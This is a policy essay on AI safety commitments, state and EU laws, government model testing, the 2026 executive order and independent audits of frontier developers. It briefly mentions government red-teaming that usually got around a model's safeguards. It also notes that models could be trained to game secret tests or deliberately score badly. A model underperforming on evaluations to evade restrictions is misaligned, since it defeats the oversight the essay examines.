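| Public reports | Partly | California: frontier developers, with risk results only from large ones. In the EU, much of the documentation goes to regulators and business customers |
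| Research on societal risks | No | Some laws require companies to assess certain risks, but not to fund research |
| Great challenges | No | None |

The companies said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. If that condition applies to the eight commitments as a whole, they should continue, because three have no legal equivalent and most of the others have only a partial one. If it applies to each commitment separately, a company could argue that its promise on marking content has expired. Its argument would be much weaker for public reports, because the White House text asks for reports on societal risks such as bias, whereas SB 53 requires risk assessment results only for catastrophic risks.

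The answer may also differ by company. Palantir, which did not appear to develop frontier models when Wang and colleagues scored it, cannot easily claim that a law for frontier developers has replaced its promises. Since the companies have said only that they "intend" to continue, an explicit withdrawal would be hard to challenge anyway. A company that quietly stopped while still advertising its commitments would run a greater risk under consumer law.

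### Objections to turning promises into law

Compliance costs money, and the burden is heaviest for small companies without a legal department. SB 53 limits this burden fairly well. Startups that train no frontier models have no obligations under it, and frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue only have to publish basic information about each model, report critical incidents and follow the whistleblower rules. The largest companies already had frameworks and model cards. The European rules apply to more companies, so cost is a stronger objection to them.

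A more serious worry is that companies will write weaker promises. If Acme can be fined for skipping a two-week test, its lawyers will suggest promising "appropriate testing" instead. Consumer law creates a similar incentive, because a company that says little about safety gives an attorney general fewer statements to use against it. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said SB 53 requires only that a company adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it, and change it as needed.

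Requiring companies to cover ten subjects and justify material changes helps somewhat because readers can see which commitments a company has weakened, but the company can still weaken them. The EU's approach protects better because a developer must evaluate its model whatever it has promised. New York's abandoned ban on unreasonably risky releases would likewise have limited what a company could launch, whatever it had promised. Under rules like these, regulators must judge what is adequate or unreasonable, and may judge badly while the science of testing is immature.

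Companies also object to following different rules in every state. For now, they can easily follow the main rules in both California and New York. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will normally meet California's 15-day deadline too. Illinois also requires audits, which add expense but do not conflict with the other laws. Lawsuits could create conflicts that are harder to resolve. Nine state courts are due to consider similar claims about ChatGPT, and one might order a change that another considers unnecessary.

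A single federal law would solve this. SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, and it does not apply where federal law overrides it. But Congress has also considered blocking state laws on AI. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general from both parties opposed such a proposal and said states needed to be able to protect their residents, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The next month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Overriding SB 53 without a federal replacement would make keeping these promises voluntary again.

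## Checking from outside: government testing and independent audits

A state can fine a company for ignoring its safety framework only if somebody finds out. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations for checking what AI developers say about themselves. Several of the authors worked at OpenAI, including Jack Clark, who later cofounded Anthropic, and others worked at Google and CSET. So the ideas were already familiar inside some of the organizations that wrote or praised the 2022 joint recommendations.

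"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" called on developers to make claims that evidence could support or undermine. It pointed out that passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the laws, technology and institutions that surround it, not because of its advertisements about safety.

Four of the recommendations concerned institutions: outside audits, red-teaming, rewards for people who report bias or safety flaws, and sharing information about incidents. Three concerned software, including audit trails, which are records of how a company built and used a system. The last three concerned hardware and computing power. One of these would have given academics more computing power to test companies' claims.

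The joint recommendation included at most one of the four institutional ideas, since its advice to disclose lessons about safety and misuse resembles incident sharing. The White House commitments included three: red-teaming, rewards and information sharing. Neither included audits. The companies could largely control the checks they adopted, because a company can choose its red team, write the rules of its bounty program and decide what to share. An auditor would have judged whether it did these things properly.

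In 2020, there was a fair excuse for not committing to independent audits, because nobody had established good techniques for auditing AI. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development", published that year, recommended only a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits. The 2023 commitments could have included at least such a task force.

Brundage and colleagues also suggested that auditors could examine where a developer gets its data and labor. An auditor with access to Sama's payslips in 2021 could have found much of what TIME later learned from leaked documents.

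### What an outside checker needs

A useful outside check needs access to the evidence, the competence to understand it, independence from the company, a standard to judge by, and a report that reaches someone who can act on it. Model weight security is a good example because it is one of the hardest things to check in public. The 2025 scoring study called for companies to disclose more about it.

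Suppose Acme AI promises that only 40 named employees can open its model weights. If Acme published the list and a plan of its defenses, thieves could learn whom to bribe and where the defenses are weakest. An auditor can read both in Acme's offices under a confidentiality agreement. She compares the list with the access system and finds that 52 accounts can open the weights. Seven of the extra accounts belong to contractors and five to people who have left the company. She also tries to copy a harmless file as large as the weights out of Acme's network, to see whether anyone notices.

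Her public report says that Acme was not limiting access as it had promised, that it closed 12 accounts within a week, and that she checked again afterward. The report tells customers whether Acme kept its promise while giving a thief very little information.

Without access, she would have had only Acme's blog posts. A less competent auditor might not have thought of copying the file, and one who hoped for more work from Acme might have left out the five former employees. She also had a specific number, 40, to check against. If Acme had promised to limit access to "staff who need it", as the White House text does, it could have argued that all 52 people needed it. And if her only reader had been Acme's head of security, nobody else could have acted when he ignored her.

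She still had to trust that Acme had shown her the real access system. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe this problem using four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception, such as a second copy of the weights on computers that Acme never mentioned. The paper describes the first level as the best of current practice and recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes the top two as not yet achievable, so even a good audit today has to assume some honesty from the company.

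An audit can also go out of date quickly, for example if Acme gives 30 new contractors access the following Monday. The authors want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. They also want automated monitoring between full audits.

### Testing by agreement

Since 2023 the American and British governments, and more recently Illinois, have tried several kinds of outside check.

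| Check | What the checkers examine | Who sees the result | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 | Major new models, before and after release | The company and the government, which may publish a report | No |
| British testing before release | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | The company and the government, which may publish a report | No |
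| US voluntary framework, 2026 | Unreleased models' abilities in cyberattacks | Unclear, because the rules are secret | Not officially |
| US export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | No published test | The government and Anthropic | Yes, and it can withdraw a model already on sale |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Whether a company followed the law and its own framework | State officials, with a redacted report for the public | No |

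In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models. The institute worked with its British counterpart to test an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it that October. The two institutes examined the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. They also tried to get around its built-in safeguards and usually succeeded.

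This evidence was valuable because it did not come from the company selling the model. But the institutes published it four weeks after the release, too late for anyone deciding on the first day whether to use the model. The agreements gave the American institute no power to delay a launch, whatever it found.

The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It told CAISI to serve as the industry's main contact for testing, to reach voluntary agreements with developers, and to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI also assesses foreign models. It evaluated China's DeepSeek models that year and did not need the company's permission, because DeepSeek publishes its weights. For a hosted model like GPT or Claude, the government has only the access the public has unless the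 developer agrees to give it more.

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. It describes its tests as a second check on companies' own work, says it is not a regulator, and leaves release decisions to the developers. The public may not know that a test has taken place. For example, Google took months to confirm that Gemini 2.5 Pro had been tested.

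With testing by agreement, governments could start without waiting for a law, and a company may show more to a tester who cannot punish it. But the company can stop cooperating, and a government that depends on its goodwill has a reason not to publish anything too embarrassing.

### The June 2026 order and the withdrawn models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. As Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directs national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. Developers can then volunteer an unreleased model to find out whether it is powerful enough to fall under the framework. The government gets access for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive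 order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Three days after the signing, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order provided the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. The order expressly disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's model Mythos and its public version, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) calls this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Americans lost access too, possibly because a website cannot easily tell which users are foreign. Anthropic restored the models on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare.

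OpenAI took the next model, GPT-5.6, to the government first. On June 26, at the government's request, it released the model to a small group of partners instead of to everyone. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

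The earlier agreements gave governments access to models but no power over their release. In June 2026 the American government showed that it had that power, but it had published no standard for using it. Outsiders could not tell why Mythos and Fable had failed or what had changed by July 1, so other companies could only ask how to avoid the same treatment.

Critics with differing views on regulation raised similar objections to this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the system an involuntary licensing regime in practice. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agreed with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but called this version arbitrary. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* described the order as part of a wider habit of governing by executive discretion.

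The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Its main concern was favoritism. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since February, and without public rules, outsiders cannot tell a safety decision from a punishment. Conner, who wrote both the Center's article and the one in Lawfare, wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, but only if they disclose the decision and courts can review it.

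### Government tests that are secret

The administration says it finished the framework on August 1, but it has not published it. On September 1 the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four government offices for the framework, the names of the participating companies, and the legal authority behind the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). As of October, Conner could not establish which models the framework covers or whether participating companies may also share their models with foreign governments. If they may not, Britain could lose pre-release access to American models.

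There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Publishing a set of hacking tests would give attackers ideas. Developers could also train their models to score well on those exact tests, or to score badly if a high score brought restrictions. The Frontier Model Forum withholds some of its biology tests for similar reasons.

A government can keep an exam's questions secret and still make public who has to take it and what happens to those who fail. Publishing the definition of a covered model, the length of the review and the way to appeal would not help a hacker. The LessWrong post includes the complaint that most AI company employees lack the security clearances to read classified rules, so the people building a model may not know what it has to pass. Smaller companies have a further disadvantage. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the large ones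 reviewed a draft at the White House in August and that smaller ones were unhappy about the secrecy.

Secret testing can still make people safer, because officials who find a dangerous ability can warn hospitals or power companies before attackers get it. It does much less to help the public verify a company's promises, because people have to trust the company's account of its model and the government's account of the test, if the government gives one.

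### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, mostly resembles California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but it also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, which includes following its own published framework. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep it compliant. For example, if a developer's framework requires two weeks of red-teaming, the auditor checks that the tests took place. She might then ask whether a manager could have launched the model on day three without anyone else's approval. If so, the developer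 may have complied this year only because the manager chose to wait.

The law also sets rules for the auditor's access to information. According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send the report to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. Only the attorney general can sue under the act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

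The law firm Cooley (2026) suggests that independent audits may be the next phase of AI regulation, in which states verify what companies disclose. It compares them to the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large online platforms. An audit would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an auditor could have asked for the tests of long-range autonomy and given an opinion on what OpenAI's framework required.

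One of the audits' two clear limits is their timing. A company that skips a test in February might not face questions about it until the following January, when the model has been on sale for 11 months and the company may already have replaced it. The auditor cannot stop a release in the meantime.

The developer largely writes the standard it is audited against. Customers may well take a clean audit to mean that the model is safe, when it means that the company did what it said it would do. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a broader assessment that also compares a company's practices with regulations and industry best practices. That would be more informative, but auditors would have to agree on what the best practices are.

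### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

According to Carahsoft, Illinois prohibits auditors from having a financial interest in the developer they audit. This presumably prevents them from owning its shares, but the developer can still pay them for the audit, since the law requires it to hire the auditor.

Suppose one audit firm is known for long lists of problems and another for brief, friendly reports. Acme can get a friendly report without bribing anyone by hiring the second firm. The first firm will notice and feel pressure to soften its own reports. This pressure is worse in a new industry with few possible clients, because an auditor that earns most of its income from Acme can't easily afford to lose the contract.

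Accountants have long had this problem. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing its accounts, which turned out to be fraudulent. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can punish them, although companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar body for AI, which would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, who also led the 2020 paper while at OpenAI, now works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing of AI companies. The authors want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a company it audited. Standard contracts would make it harder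 for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. The authors also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Some of the alternatives also have problems. The 2020 paper mentioned Consumer Reports, an independent organization that tests products for the public. Its testers can buy those products in a shop, but an outside tester can't buy access to Anthropic's logs of who has used its systems. A state could collect a fee from every large developer and assign the auditors itself. Developers could then no longer shop for auditors, but officials would need to know which auditors were good. The 2020 paper also described a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the safety outcomes it wants and private organizations compete to provide the detailed oversight.

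Current arrangements are less independent than most of these. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, companies usually give outside testers non-public access under individually negotiated contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms. The developer can influence what the testers examine, when, and what they publish. A favorable report under such a contract is still evidence, but readers cannot tell whether an unfavorable one went unpublished.

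Several of the paper's coauthors work for organizations that test AI models or might provide audits, such as METR and Apollo Research. Compulsory audits would probably bring these organizations more work. That is a reason to read the proposals carefully but not to dismiss them, because these coauthors also know more than most people about what companies refuse to show.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

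In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. He also committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They could observe a model during training and see how staff use it before release, which a tester who receives a finished model cannot do. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that the evaluators had started work.

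He also outlined a possible law with five elements:

- assessments of risk
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors
- government control over the pace of frontier development, including the power to block risky training

Under the speed limit, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). A company that waits alone gives its competitors time to catch up, which may explain why Anthropic's own limit is much shorter than the one it wants for everyone.

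The power to block training would go further than any of the voluntary texts or state laws. It would apply before a model exists, and it could prevent harm from models a company uses only internally. It would also require the most judgment, because officials would have to estimate how dangerous a model will be before anyone can test it. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help by telling officials what is happening inside the company, provided the law lets the evaluators report to the government and protects them if the company objects.

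The plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means an industry has shaped its regulation to serve itself. In September, Sacks had said that developers were responsible for making their technology safe and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

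Regulatory capture is a reasonable worry, because small companies would have the most trouble affording audits and evaluators, and rules based on Anthropic's existing practices would cost Anthropic the least to follow. But a law can exempt small companies, as the state laws largely do, and a limit on how fast companies build new models would most restrict the leading companies, including Anthropic.

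Sacks's own position has a similar weakness. If developers are responsible for safety and nobody outside checks their work, they have even more control over the rules than if they had captured a regulator.

The administration's main response that September was another voluntary agreement. Trump and six companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the audits are supposed to be independent and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The commitment to audits is an advance on 2023, when the companies promised none. Basu (2026) was more critical in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,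 summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Some people who want regulation distrust Amodei's role in designing it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump foolish to say that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic made its commitment to embedded evaluators unilaterally, so it can end it. Congress could meet much of Noah's objection by writing embedded evaluators into law and having an agency choose them, pay them from a fee on all large developers, and receive their reports directly. Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which may give such a bill a better chance, though Trump could still veto it.
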